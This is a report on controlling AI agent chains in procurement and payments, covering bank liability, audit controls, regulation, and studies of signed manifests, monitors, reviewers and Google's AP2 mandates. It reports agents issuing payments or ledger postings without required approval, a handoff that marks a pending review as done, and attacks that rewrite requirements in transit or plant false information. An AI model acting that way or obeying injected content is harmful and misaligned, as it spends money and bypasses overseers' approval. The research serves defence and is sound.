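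The firm can protect itself by giving limits to its bank as well as to its agents. According to an official comment on Article 4A, printed in the South Carolina Senate's *Journal of the Senate*, the bank must also prove that it followed any instruction restricting which orders it may accept. If the firm had told its bank to pay this supplier only at the account on file, that restriction would not depend on any handoff between agents.

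The New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* sets a separate rule for orders that name an unintended payee, exceed the intended amount or duplicate an earlier order. The rule protects the customer only if the order went through a procedure for detecting errors, the customer followed that procedure, and the bank would have found the error by following it too. For example, the bank might have agreed to hold any payment to the supplier above €60,000. If the payment agent then typed €75,600 instead of €57,600 and the bank failed to hold the payment, the firm would not have to bear the excess €18,000, which the bank could try to recover from the supplier. The original overpayment fits this rule less easily, because the payment agent sent the exact amount of an invoice that the firm owed under the contract, and the bank's procedure would have found no error in it.

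Once the bank reports that it has accepted or charged such an erroneous order, a customer entitled to relief must also take ordinary care to find the error and tell the bank within a reasonable time, at most 90 days. Otherwise, the customer is liable for any loss the bank proves it suffered from the delay, up to the amount of the order. For an unauthorized order, a customer who reports late loses only interest, according to the official comment printed by the South Carolina Senate. A firm that lets an agent file the bank's notices unread could therefore lose a claim it would otherwise have won.

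A changed account number raises a different problem because payment orders usually contain both a name and a number. A payment agent might give the supplier's correct name but copy a fraudster's account number from a false invoice. Under the New York State Senate's *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, the receiving bank may pay by number if it does not know that the name and number refer to different people, and it does not have to check. LexisNexis (2019) notes that the rule applies even if the bank is negligent, and that it is meant to encourage automation.

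The firm does not have to pay for this transfer if it proves that the fraudster was not entitled to the money, unless its bank proves that it warned the firm beforehand about payment by number. A signed notice is enough proof, so a firm that signed one when it opened its account would bear the loss and have to try to recover the money from the fraudster. If the agent had copied both the name and the number from the false invoice, they would match, and this rule would not apply.

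Graziano and Moraites (2025), writing for the American Bar Association, advise firms to use callbacks and several levels of approval, which can prevent both the loss and legal liability. In the laptop example, someone would call the supplier before accepting a new account, using a number already on file because the fraudster chose the one on the invoice.

### Accurate books and missing approvals

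A firm can break accounting rules even when it loses no money. Under section 13(b)(2) of the US Securities Exchange Act, companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission must keep books that reflect their transactions accurately and in reasonable detail. They must also have controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's authorization. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires these companies' management to assess internal control over financial reporting every year. These are the procedures meant to make the accounts reliable, including controls against spending that management has not authorized.

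The firm could meet the first duty despite the laptop overpayment, which could still reveal a weakness in its controls. The ledger would correctly show €57,600 paid to the right supplier for 40 laptops, although nobody had authorized more than €48,000. If the money had gone to a fraudster, the ledger could also be wrong, because it would show the invoice as settled while the firm probably still owed the supplier. The ledger would also help establish the cost of the mistake. If the firm can reclaim all its VAT, the overpayment costs it €8,000 rather than €9,600, because it recovers the extra €1,600 of VAT.

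A false "approved" status can break a control without causing any such loss. Suppose the price and account are correct, but a summary changes "security review requested" to "security review done". The purchasing agent orders the laptops on March 3, and the payment agent pays €48,000 on March 10. The security team finishes its review on March 17 and finds no problem. The firm has 40 suitable laptops at the agreed price, and its system now correctly shows the review as complete. But the agents ordered and paid for the laptops before anyone had given the required approval.

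How serious this is depends on the purpose of the condition. If the review was only a security team rule, the firm has broken its own policy, but its financial controls may have worked. If management had required the review before the money could be spent, the firm also made an unauthorized payment. Under AS 2201, the US standard for auditing internal control, the severity of a weakness depends on how likely the controls are to miss an error in the accounts and how large that error could be, whether or not one has occurred. One laptop order would hardly matter to a large company, but if the same faulty summary step handles every purchase, an auditor has to consider all the payments that relied on it.

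To prove that a payment was approved when it was made, the firm needs a dated record of who approved what, up to what amount and on what conditions. If software overwrites the status each time it changes, a status of "approved" on the day of the audit does not show what the status was on the day of payment. The firm should also keep the original request and a record of each handoff between agents.

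The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* lets firms use electronic copies to meet legal record-keeping duties, provided the copies stay accurate and accessible. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws recommends keeping a message's routing information along with its content, because nobody knows in advance what will matter. Under section 15, an automatic acknowledgment proves that a message arrived, but not that its content was unchanged. Similarly, a log entry showing that the purchasing agent received a handoff does not prove that the handoff still contained the security review.

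The laptop firm has separate agents for ordering and paying, but this may not be enough to segregate duties. If the payment agent accepts "approved" because the purchasing agent wrote it, the second check adds nothing. The check would be more independent if the payment agent looked up the approval in the security team's own system. An employee who can change both agents' instructions controls both steps, even if the agents have different names and access rights.

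### What governments and supervisors say

The Australian government published *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* on August 10, 2026. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) wrote the report at the Gradient Institute, a research organization, with funding from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to any action, so firms can use it as voluntary guidance.

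Reid and colleagues sort systems by how much governance the agents share. With singular governance, one organization controls every agent. With federated governance, several organizations use a shared environment under agreed rules. In open environments, agents meet over public infrastructure with no central authority. The controls available to a firm, and who can apply them, depend on the type of governance.

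The four agents in the laptop chain all belong to one firm, which can change their instructions, attach the original request to every handoff and stop a payment. If the supplier also used an agent to negotiate, the firm could no longer inspect or correct everything that affected the deal. The supplier's agent might shorten "delivery in May, not confirmed" to "delivery in May", and only the supplier could change how its agent writes summaries. On a shared marketplace, both sides could agree to mark every delivery date as confirmed or unconfirmed. Between strangers on the open internet, nobody might be able to enforce such a rule.

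Banking supervisors have general guidance on AI and models, but it may not fit agents well. In 2026, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, consulted on a consolidated version of its guidelines. Doyle-Spare (2026) argued in response, in *Agentic AI Governance in the Reasoning Layer*, that the proposed text ignores agents. She says the only document about AI among the 76 source guidelines is a March 2022 newsletter, which covers machine learning models but not agents. Her submission is on the Bank for International Settlements' website, but it is the opinion of an independent practitioner, not of the Committee.

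Doyle-Spare's main example is a bank whose credit, collateral and loan monitoring systems each define "approved" differently. An agent that uses all of them has to choose a working definition, possibly one that no credit committee has authorized. Every system could then record a correct result even though the bank had approved a loan on the wrong basis. She proposes checking the agent's definition against an authorized one before it acts. The example is hypothetical, and she gives no evidence of how often this happens. The guidance she asks for would also closely follow her own published framework.

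She also criticizes SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, as outcome-based and designed for deterministic models. That description is too narrow, because SR 11-7 also covered statistical models, whose predictions are uncertain, and banks following it had to examine a model's design and assumptions as well as its results. But it defined a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, such as the probability that a borrower will default. An agent that changes "pending" to "approved" produces no such estimate, so a bank could validate everything that SR 11-7 defined as a model and still miss the change.

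The lack of specific guidance does not exempt anyone from general duties. Under Article 10 of UNCITRAL's model law, a party that breaks a legal rule cannot excuse itself merely because it used an automated system, unless the law provides otherwise.

### Evidence across several companies

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) in the US Senate on July 21, 2026. It has only been introduced, so it does not yet impose any duties. According to Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, the bill concerns agents that a user has authorized in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. It would generally require them to keep real-time records of what they do for users. NIST, the US standards agency, would have to identify or develop technical standards for verifying a user's authorization and keeping auditable records.

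Luitel criticizes the bill for not expressly requiring a chain of evidence across the companies involved. In his example, a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the retailer has the order, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate without anything linking the charge to the instruction. The retailer may see only a valid login token that the user approved weeks earlier for purchases in general.

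Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into limits that software can enforce and show them to the user for approval before the agent starts. The provider would keep the original wording and sign the approved limits, and the retailer would check those limits before accepting an order. Every company would record the same random reference number for the task, which would link their records but would not authorize anything by itself. Because the number could reveal a user's activity across companies, it should be short-lived and visible only to those involved in the task. Google's payment protocol for agents already produces some of this evidence, but it does not specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their records.

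Luitel's step of showing the limits to the user would have helped with the laptops. If the manager had seen "limit: €48,000 before VAT", the manager could have corrected the error before the sourcing agent contacted any supplier. The task reference would have mattered less, because one firm ran all four agents and could link their records itself. The firm would still need records from the supplier and the bank to reconstruct the whole purchase.

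NIST is also working on agent identity and permissions, but its draft concept paper of February 2026 starts with agents inside organizations and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. That first stage would suit the laptop firm's internal chain, but not a purchase involving unfamiliar agents from several companies.

### What altered payments could cost in a year

A firm can estimate its losses from altered payments by multiplying the number of payments it makes by the share that agents alter, the share of those that checks miss, the average amount and the share of the money that it cannot recover. Suppose it makes 50,000 payments a year, averaging €8,400, and agents alter 0.2% of them, or 100 payments. If checks catch 80% of these, they miss 20 payments worth €168,000. If the firm recovers half of that money, it loses €84,000 a year.

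This is 0.02% of the €420 million the firm pays out, or €1.68 per payment. All the inputs are assumptions, and changing just one of them changes the result considerably.

| Changed assumption | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| None | €84,000 |
| Agents alter 0.5% of payments | €210,000 |
| Checks catch 60% of altered payments | €168,000 |
| Checks catch 95% of altered payments | €21,000 |
| The firm recovers nothing | €168,000 |
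| Only a sixth of each altered payment is at stake | €14,000 |

The last row reflects the laptop order, where the overpayment was €9,600 of €57,600, or one-sixth. The basic estimate assumes the whole payment could be lost, as when money goes to the wrong account. The recovery rate also depends on the type of error. An honest company that received someone else's money will probably return it, while a fraudster will not. A supplier with a valid contract at €1,200 per laptop may have no duty to refund anything.

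The estimate excludes late fees, lost discounts, extra audit work and the cost of correcting the 80 errors that the firm catches. It also includes no cost for a false approval that led to a correct payment, although the firm may have to repair the control and review other purchases.

The loss in a bad year can far exceed the average. If the errors were independent and every payment were exactly €8,400, the number of missed errors in a year would usually be between 12 and 29, and the loss between about €50,000 and €122,000. Real payments vary widely in size. Suppose ten of the 50,000 payments are for €2 million each, while the overall average remains €8,400. If one of these goes to the wrong account and the firm recovers half, it loses €1 million, about twelve times the average annual loss.

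If error rates were the same for payments of all sizes, this would happen about once in 250 years, and the ten large payments would contribute only €4,000 to the expected annual loss of €84,000. But attackers have good reason to choose large payments. If the risk for those ten were ten times as high, the chance of such a loss would be 4% a year, and the expected annual loss would rise to €120,000.

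A single altered field can also cause repeated errors. If a wrong account number gets into a supplier's record, every payment to that supplier goes to the wrong account until someone notices. A firm that paid €100,000 a month and received a complaint after two months would have misdirected €200,000. If it recovered half, it would still lose €100,000, more than the average annual loss.

Comparing the ten largest payments with their original requests would take only ten reviews and could prevent a €1 million loss. Under the basic assumptions, it would save at most €4,000 a year on average, so a firm that looked only at the average might spend most of its effort on ordinary invoices.

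## Tests of structured specifications and automatic checks

An employee can compare ten large payments with the original requests, but a firm that makes 50,000 payments a year needs software to check the rest. Software can only do this if the request is in a form it can test, so a structured specification states the request as named fields and rules instead of free text.

### The laptop request as a specification

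| Field | Source wording | Rule for the software |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | "up to 40 laptops" | All orders under this request add up to at most 40 |
| Supplier | "an approved supplier" | The supplier is on the approved list on the day of the order |
| Total including tax | "at most €48,000 including 20% VAT" | Price, VAT and all other charges add up to at most 48,000 |
| Currency | "€" | Euros only |
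| Prerequisite | "no order before a security review" | The security team's own record shows a completed review of this laptop model, with no objection |
| Approver | None | Only the security team can mark the review complete |
| Fallback | None | Until then, agents may request the review or hold the quotation |
| Payee | "only to the bank account on file" | The account in the payment matches the one in the supplier's record |

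The manager did not say who approves the review or what agents may do in the meantime, so the firm has to fill in those two fields. The manager should confirm them because there is no source wording to compare them with.

Before an order goes out, a deterministic check tests it against the rules. It would block the €57,600 order, for example. It applies the rules the same way every time, but it can't detect errors in the rules themselves.

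| Error | Does the check catch it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The sourcing agent agrees €1,200 per laptop before VAT | Yes | The total exceeds €48,000 |
| A handoff says the pending review is done | Yes | The software reads the security team's record, not the handoff |
| The account on the invoice replaces the account on file | Yes | The two numbers differ |
| An agent places two orders for 30 laptops each | Only if the rule adds up orders | Each order alone is below 40 |
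| The specification gives €48,000 as a limit before VAT | No | 40 × €1,200 meets the wrong limit exactly |
| The specification leaves out the security review | No | There is no rule to break |
| A fraudster has already changed the supplier's record | No | The payment matches the false record |

Anyone filling in a field called "total including tax" must at least decide what the €48,000 covers. That helps later agents only if they all define the field the same way. Salesforce has proposed a shared semantic layer, a common set of meanings for agents, but the proposal is not evidence that agents would make fewer errors with it.

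### An experiment with signed requirements

Chen and colleagues tested structured specifications in a small system of agents. An orchestrator reads a fictional business request, which the other agents don't see, and writes a handoff. Two workers then each propose part of the decision, and a merger agent combines their proposals.

One request concerns administrator rights, a security review and a supplier's remote access, each of which can be on or off. Administrator rights require the review, and if the review is on, remote access must be off. The requester would prefer administrator rights and remote access without a review. If the second rule is lost, switching everything on satisfies the first rule and two of the three preferences, so it looks like the best decision. In all 48 tasks, losing or altering one particular requirement makes a forbidden decision look best.

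Chen and colleagues compared free text, JSON (a text format with named fields) and manifests. In the JSON version, the orchestrator listed the requirements as ordinary sentences. In the manifests, it copied each requirement word for word and added a formal rule, such as "if the review is on, remote access is off". Software discarded any entry whose quotation did not appear in the request or whose rule was invalid. In the signed version of the manifests, the software also added a digital signature that would reveal later changes.

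After the merger made its decision, software checked it against every rule in the manifest. If the decision broke a rule, the merger had one chance to correct it, and the software blocked it if it still broke a rule. For comparison, one version of the JSON handoff used a language model as its checker, and the researchers supplied the correct requirements for one version of the signed manifest.

Each of the six methods ran on all 48 tasks under five conditions, for a total of 1,440 runs. All runs used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The table shows how often the system carried out a decision that broke a requirement.

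| Handoff | No attack | Shortened by a model | Requirement rewritten in transit | False information to a worker | False information to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 75.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| JSON | 56.2% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| JSON with a model as checker | 18.8% | 16.7% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
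| Signed manifest | 14.6% | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest with correct requirements | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across the three attacks, the rate fell from 69.4% with JSON to 9.0% with signed manifests. The signature made a difference only when someone rewrote a requirement in transit. Without the signature, the software checked the decision against the forged rule and usually let the decision through. The 0% in that column follows from the design, because any change to a signed manifest invalidates the signature. The system then stopped before the workers started, so it completed none of those tasks.

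Manifests did not lead to more correct decisions. Without an attack, the system carried out 21 correct and 27 forbidden decisions with JSON. With signed manifests, it carried out 21 correct and seven forbidden decisions, refused to act in 19 runs, and failed to produce a usable manifest in one. When Chen and colleagues compared unsigned manifests with JSON in the two conditions without an attacker, the share of correct decisions differed by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −16.7 to 18.8.

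The software blocked bad decisions but didn't help the agents find good ones. If it stops the €57,600 order, the firm keeps its money, but someone still has to find laptops at €1,000 each. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how quickly a person can deal with a refusal. Delaying a laptop order does little harm, but a late payment to a critical supplier could stop production.

### Errors made before signing

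The manifests with correct requirements never led to a forbidden decision, so the remaining errors came from extraction, the step in which the orchestrator turns the request into rules. Without an attack, 80.9% of the manifests correctly stated the requirement that the task was designed to test.

Most of the faulty entries quoted the request accurately. Of 139 entries that passed the software's tests, 54 turned a preference into a requirement. If the manager had written "preferably delivered in May", such an entry could block a supplier who delivers in June. An entry could also quote "at most €48,000 including 20% VAT" correctly but attach a rule that limits the price before VAT.

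Chen and colleagues then attacked this step by adding a false statement to the material that the orchestrator read before writing the manifest. With signed manifests, the share of runs that ended in a forbidden decision rose from 14.6% to 37.5% with Qwen3-8B, from 11.1% to 63.9% with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and from 16.7% to 97.2% with Google's gemma-4-12b. In all of these forbidden decisions, the manifest was already wrong when the software signed it.

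The test for exact quotations could not stop the attack, because the false statement was in the text the orchestrator received. The same could happen to the laptop firm if its intake agent reads a supplier's price quote together with the manager's request. The firm can reduce the risk by extracting requirements only from the manager's own text and asking the manager to confirm them before software signs anything.

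Chen and colleagues also wrote software that checks a manifest before signing it. The software does not sign if the manifest fails to cover a sentence in the request that contains a word such as "must", if an entry lacks a source, or if an entry treats a preference as mandatory. When applied to the recorded runs, it blocked every forbidden decision that had followed the attack.

However, the software also refused 45.8% of requests without an attack for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. The 22 refusals for Qwen3-8B stopped only four correct decisions, because seven of the requests had led to a forbidden decision and 11 had produced no decision. The software stopped one correct decision for gpt-oss-20b and none for gemma-4-12b.

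These results are a best case because Chen and colleagues took some of the software's word lists from the wording of their own attacks. A differently worded attack might get past the software. It also does not compare the numbers in a rule with the quoted sentence, so it could sign a limit that has the wrong tax basis.

### Software and language models as checkers

In the runs with signed manifests, Chen and colleagues compared the software checker with a language model that checked the same decisions against the same manifests. The language model's assessments did not affect the outcome. In the runs where a worker or the merger had received false information, Qwen3-8B's first decision broke a requirement 61 times. The software caught 48 of these violations (78.7%), and the language model checker caught 36 (59.0%).

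The software applies its rules without error, so it must have missed the 13 violations because rules were missing or wrong. The model used the same faulty manifests and also made its own mistakes. In a separate group of 28 correct decisions, the model raised 12 more false alarms than the software.

The comparison covers only one small model. The other two models broke too few requirements for a reliable test, with four violations for gpt-oss-20b and 11 for gemma-4-12b. Chen and colleagues did not try a stronger model or a better prompt for the checker, either of which might narrow the gap.

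A model checker also offers little protection if it receives only an altered handoff. When someone rewrote a requirement in transit, the JSON system with a model checker still carried out forbidden decisions in 83.3% of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 94.4% with gemma-4-12b. The checker compared the decision with the forged requirement, and the two matched. Checking the decision against the original request would avoid this, as in the checkpoint calculations.

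Checking each purchase uses more tokens. On average across all five conditions, a run with plain JSON used 8,961 tokens. Unsigned manifests used 18% more, signed manifests 25% more, and JSON with a model checker 51% more. The figure for signed manifests is hard to interpret because it includes a model that assessed decisions only for comparison, which a firm wouldn't need, while tampered runs lowered the average by stopping early. The 18% for unsigned manifests is probably a better guide to the extra tokens signed manifests would need, as signing requires hardly any computation.

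How often the system refused legitimate requests depended on the model. Without an attack, signed manifests led to refusals in 39.6% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 5.6% with gemma-4-12b and 2.8% with gpt-oss-20b. But gpt-oss-20b also failed to produce a usable manifest for eight of its 36 tasks. A person has to take over the purchase after either a refusal or a failed manifest, so a firm has to count both.

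Software is better for checking amounts, accounts and dates, provided its rules are right. A language model can check conditions that have no obvious rule, such as whether a laptop is suitable for video editing.

### Why studies of structured formats seem to disagree

The audience allowlist and the restoration of a blocker's four fields almost eliminated forbidden disclosures and actions. But Chen and colleagues found JSON only slightly safer than free text. They cite a similar result from Wang and colleagues' study of boundary markers, in which JSON with fixed fields did not reliably outperform free text. These results are compatible because some studies gave agents a correct specification, some had a model write one, and others changed only the format.

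The runs without an attack show how much this matters. Each cell gives the share of forbidden decisions, then the share of correct ones.

| What the agents received | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% / 37.5% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The same kind of content as JSON | 56.2% / 43.8% | 2.8% / 97.2% | 8.3% / 91.7% |
| A signed manifest written by a model, with a software check | 14.6% / 43.8% | 11.1% / 63.9% | 16.7% / 77.8% |
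| A signed manifest with correct requirements, with a software check | 0% / 60.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

Changing the format from free text to JSON prevented three forbidden decisions in 48 runs. The JSON version didn't check the final decision, so an agent could still ignore a requirement that had arrived intact. A fixed format seems more useful when a model shortens the handoff. Shortening raised the share of forbidden decisions from 62.5% to 75.0% with free text, but the share stayed at 56.2% with JSON. This fits the earlier finding that blockers in a fixed structure survived compression well enough to prevent forbidden actions.

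A model-written manifest helps if the check prevents more errors than extraction adds. Qwen3-8B made so many mistakes with JSON that even imperfect rules caught many of them. The other two models rarely broke a requirement with JSON, and manifests led to three more forbidden decisions for each in 36 runs. Chen and colleagues did not test whether these small differences could be due to chance. Correct decisions fell by more, from 35 to 23 with gpt-oss-20b and from 33 to 28 with gemma-4-12b.

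More capable models may resemble the second group. In an exploratory test, GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, made no forbidden decisions with JSON in 12 tasks without an attack, and one with signed manifests. Chen and colleagues did not test the leading models. If a firm's agents already follow requirements reliably, signed manifests may be useful mainly for protecting against tampering.

With correct requirements, the system did better on both measures but still refused to act in 39.6% of runs. The laptop firm could avoid part of the extraction problem with a request form that has separate fields for the total including tax, the prerequisites and the payee. The manager might fill in the form wrongly, but no model would have to work out the rules from a paragraph.

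### Checking each action against the original request

A specification can be stored centrally instead of being passed from agent to agent. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared these two approaches for records of permissions. Their 600 office tasks, 90 of them in finance, combine work that agents should do with actions that need the user's approval first. None of the tasks involves an attacker.

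In one task, the user asks for checks on pending supplier payments and a draft payment batch. Nobody may issue, confirm or post anything until the user approves. But the agents have tools that issue payments and post to the ledger, so they could complete the process without permission.

Single agents took reserved actions in 0.4% of tasks, and agents that worked together as equals did so in 0.7%. When supervisors divided the work among other agents, the rate was 11.7% overall, rising from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three. But supervised systems completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with about 86% for the other two designs, so firms have a reason to use them.

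More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, however many levels there were, so extra levels added few losses. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra levels gave agents more opportunities to act without the missing restriction. But the deeper systems also made more handoffs and tool calls, so depth may not be the only cause.

Agents took reserved actions more often when a stronger model led a weaker one than when either model filled every role. In supervised systems made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, agents took reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks. The rate was 9.4% in systems that used only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, and 24.9% when Sol led and Nano did the work. Sol often left out the restriction when it passed on the task, and Nano was more likely than Sol to take a reserved action. Because Sol rarely took such actions itself, a firm that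 tested only its lead model would not discover the problem.

In both defences, a separate agent reads the original request and the list of tools, then writes a rule for each tool specifying what the tool may do and whether it may be used now, only after approval, or never. A monitor outside the chain then checks every tool call. In the defence with a central record, the monitor always applies the rules written from the original request. In the other defence, each agent passes the rules on and may tighten but not loosen them, as in the authority attenuation that Darapaneni and colleagues propose.

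| | Central record | Rules passed along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized actions | Fewer with every model setup, but not zero | None |
| Required calls blocked | Up to 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Effect on completed tasks | A change of up to 4.5 points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |
| Extra tokens | 6.6–19.3% | 16.2–42.0% |

Agents made the rules too strict when passing them on because they could not foresee what later agents would need. In the laptop chain, the sourcing agent might remove the permission to make payments because sourcing does not require it. The payment agent would then be unable to pay even a correct invoice. Authority attenuation works well only if agents keep the permissions that later steps need.

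The central record distinguished reserved actions from required ones with 97.7–99.2% accuracy, even though a model wrote its rules. Deciding whether a tool needs approval is probably easier than writing a formula for every requirement, which would explain why the record worked better than the manifests. Specifying an invoice limit with a tax basis would be closer to writing a formula.

Xu and colleagues did not test what happens if every agent receives the original request again, because the agents never saw the central record. In the main tests, software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so the results don't show whether a person would have recognized an action that should not go ahead.

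### Checks on intent

A monitor can also check whether a delegated task still serves the original purpose. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) combines such an intent check with two deterministic checks in a system designed for US federal agencies. Before an agent delegates work, a keyword filter and a small language model compare the new task with the user's goal. The deterministic checks then allow only listed calls to other systems and listed types of output.

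Patil tested the checks on 150 attacks and 366 legitimate requests. With a standard model, the intent check alone caught 13.3% of the attacks. The list of permitted calls caught 86.7%, and together with the list of permitted outputs it caught all of them, with no false alarms. Adding the intent check could not raise this detection rate, but it stopped some attacks before an agent had received any authority.

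Additional training raised the intent model's detection rate from 1.7% to 88.3% in a separate evaluation based on 190 examples. But the intent check caught only 13% of malicious tasks that had been carefully reworded in another test. A task's wording may not reveal its purpose. Patil gives the example of a statistical summary of denied claims, which could serve quality control or help an agency deny more claims.

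The perfect score depends on the test, because Patil designed both the defence and the attacks, and chose attack categories that at least one of the checks could catch. Tests with other attack strategies also found no failures, but no outside group built a benchmark for the defence.

These checks would also miss an early or overpriced laptop order, because the purchasing agent is allowed to place orders. The software would need rules like those in the laptop specification to stop such an order.

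### Layers of reviewers

Several specialized reviewers can check the work instead of one. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals*, Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues (2026) describe such a system for financial analysis, which their company, Isotopes AI, sells. A planning agent sets out the steps and the criteria for success, and the user approves the plan. Other agents then do the work, and reviewing agents can reject it and have it redone. The reviewers run on models from different providers than the agents they check, to make shared mistakes less likely.

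In one accounts-payable task, the system compared nine invoices from three suppliers with the recorded expenses. On the first attempt, its code for reading the invoices missed invoice numbers for one supplier, issue dates for another and dollar totals for the third. The code reviewer found all three gaps and had the extraction redone. The system then matched eight invoices and correctly reported that payment of the ninth was still pending.

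Vijayaraghavan and colleagues also analysed 522 sessions with customers.

| Outcome | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a retry | 130 | 24.9% |
| Accepted after the code reviewer requested changes | 337 | 64.6% |
| Accepted after the chart reviewer requested changes | 7 | 1.3% |
| Accepted after the final reviewer requested changes | 7 | 1.3% |
| Rejected by the user | 41 | 7.9% |

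These figures do not show how many errors the reviewers caught, because reviewers might also have rejected correct work, and Vijayaraghavan and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. Users might also have accepted wrong results without noticing, so the true error rate could be higher than 7.9%. If a plan gave the laptop budget without its tax basis, every reviewer could approve a result that met the plan but not the manager's instruction. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues list ambiguous requirements among the reasons users rejected results that all the reviewers had approved.

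The final reviewer examined 48 sessions that still had problems after the earlier reviews, and its corrections led to acceptance in seven. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues estimate that another equally effective reviewer would save only about six more. Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the credits charged to customers in the 392 sessions that needed changes or ended in rejection.

In a smaller comparison, the system had to find a $40 discrepancy in the same nine invoices. It succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, while a single agent succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.14 in Fisher's exact test). When Vijayaraghavan and colleagues asked the single agent to verify five correct answers, it changed three of them to wrong ones.

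## Signed payment mandates and human approval

To check a payment, software or a person needs a reliable record of what the payer authorized. A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a payer has authorized an agent to buy or pay. Google introduced a protocol for mandates, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards, will continue standardizing the protocol.

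### How AP2 works

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles. A shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the purchase, a merchant sells the goods, and a payment processor handles the merchant's payments. A credential provider, such as a digital wallet, supplies the user's means of payment. The trusted surface is a screen that shows the user what they are about to approve. One company can play several roles. The trusted surface must not use a language model, and every role must do its checks in deterministic code.

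The checkout mandate covers what the user is buying, and the payment mandate covers the payment for it. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for a purchase the agent has not yet found, while a closed mandate covers one specific purchase.

When the user is present, the purchase in AP2's *Flow Examples* runs as follows:

1. The shopping agent assembles a cart, and the merchant turns it into a signed checkout with the items and prices.
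2. Software calculates a hash of the signed checkout. A hash is a short string that works like a fingerprint, so changing one digit of the checkout produces a different hash. Both closed mandates contain this hash, which ties the payment to the checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows the user the content of both mandates. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
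4. The credential provider checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with its own cart and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the user wants to leave, they first sign open mandates that name the agent's key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs the closed mandates itself and sends them with the open ones. If a merchant or credential provider cannot tell whether the purchase meets a limit, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase.

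| Role | What it receives | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | Checkout mandate | The signatures, the hash of its own checkout, and any limits on merchants and items |
| Credential provider and, where involved, card network | Payment mandate | The signatures and any limits on the payment, such as amount and payee |
| Payment processor | Payment token | Whether the token covers this checkout |

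None of these roles compares the mandates with the user's original request, which only the user can do. When the user plans to be absent, AP2 requires the agent to repeat back what it expects to buy and get the user's approval.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed this exact content and that nobody has changed it since. The key may belong to the user or to the company that provides the agent. If it belongs to the company, the company is vouching for the user's consent. Matching hashes show that the payment belongs to the checkout.

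The shopping agent works out what the user wants and then writes the mandates' content, and AP2 does not specify how it should do this. An error made before signing therefore receives a valid signature, as with signed manifests.

Suppose the laptop firm uses AP2 and the manager signs open mandates. AP2's *Payment Mandate* lets the manager restrict the payee and the amount, and a maximum of €48,000 would stop a payment of €57,600. But an agent that assumed the budget excluded VAT would add 20% and write a maximum of €57,600. If the manager signed without noticing the error, the overpayment would pass every later check. In a dispute, the mandate would be evidence that the manager had approved the higher amount. Still, the manager would have seen the figure before the purchase, unlike in the original chain.

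Other parts of the laptop request are harder to express. The item rule in AP2's *Checkout Mandate* requires checkout quantities to match the mandate exactly. "Up to 40 laptops" would become "40 laptops", and an order for 38 would fail. The two standard limits for checkouts concern merchants and items, so neither can make the order wait for a security review. The firm could define a new limit, but the merchant's software would have to support it. It would be simpler for the manager to sign only after the security team has finished its review.

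AP2 also covers only part of the laptop chain. Its current specification does not define how one shopping agent would pass a mandate to another, but the laptop request goes through four agents. Google designed the initial version for payment methods such as credit and debit cards, with support for bank transfers planned for later. A firm that pays an invoice by bank transfer after delivery would have to adapt AP2.

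### Security analyses of AP2

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) built a threat model, a systematic list of what an attacker could do, for version 0.2. They divided a purchase into five phases and considered five ways to set up the agents and their tools. Even assuming that nobody could forge a signature, they identified 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one setup. They found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own system and demonstrated all eight high-risk threats on it.

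Aviv and colleagues' main finding is that an attacker can influence the purchase before anyone signs. False information can reach the shopping agent through product catalogues, tool results or messages from other agents, and the user may then sign a mandate for something they did not intend. The count of 48 depends on how finely the researchers divided the threats and does not measure how often such attacks occur.

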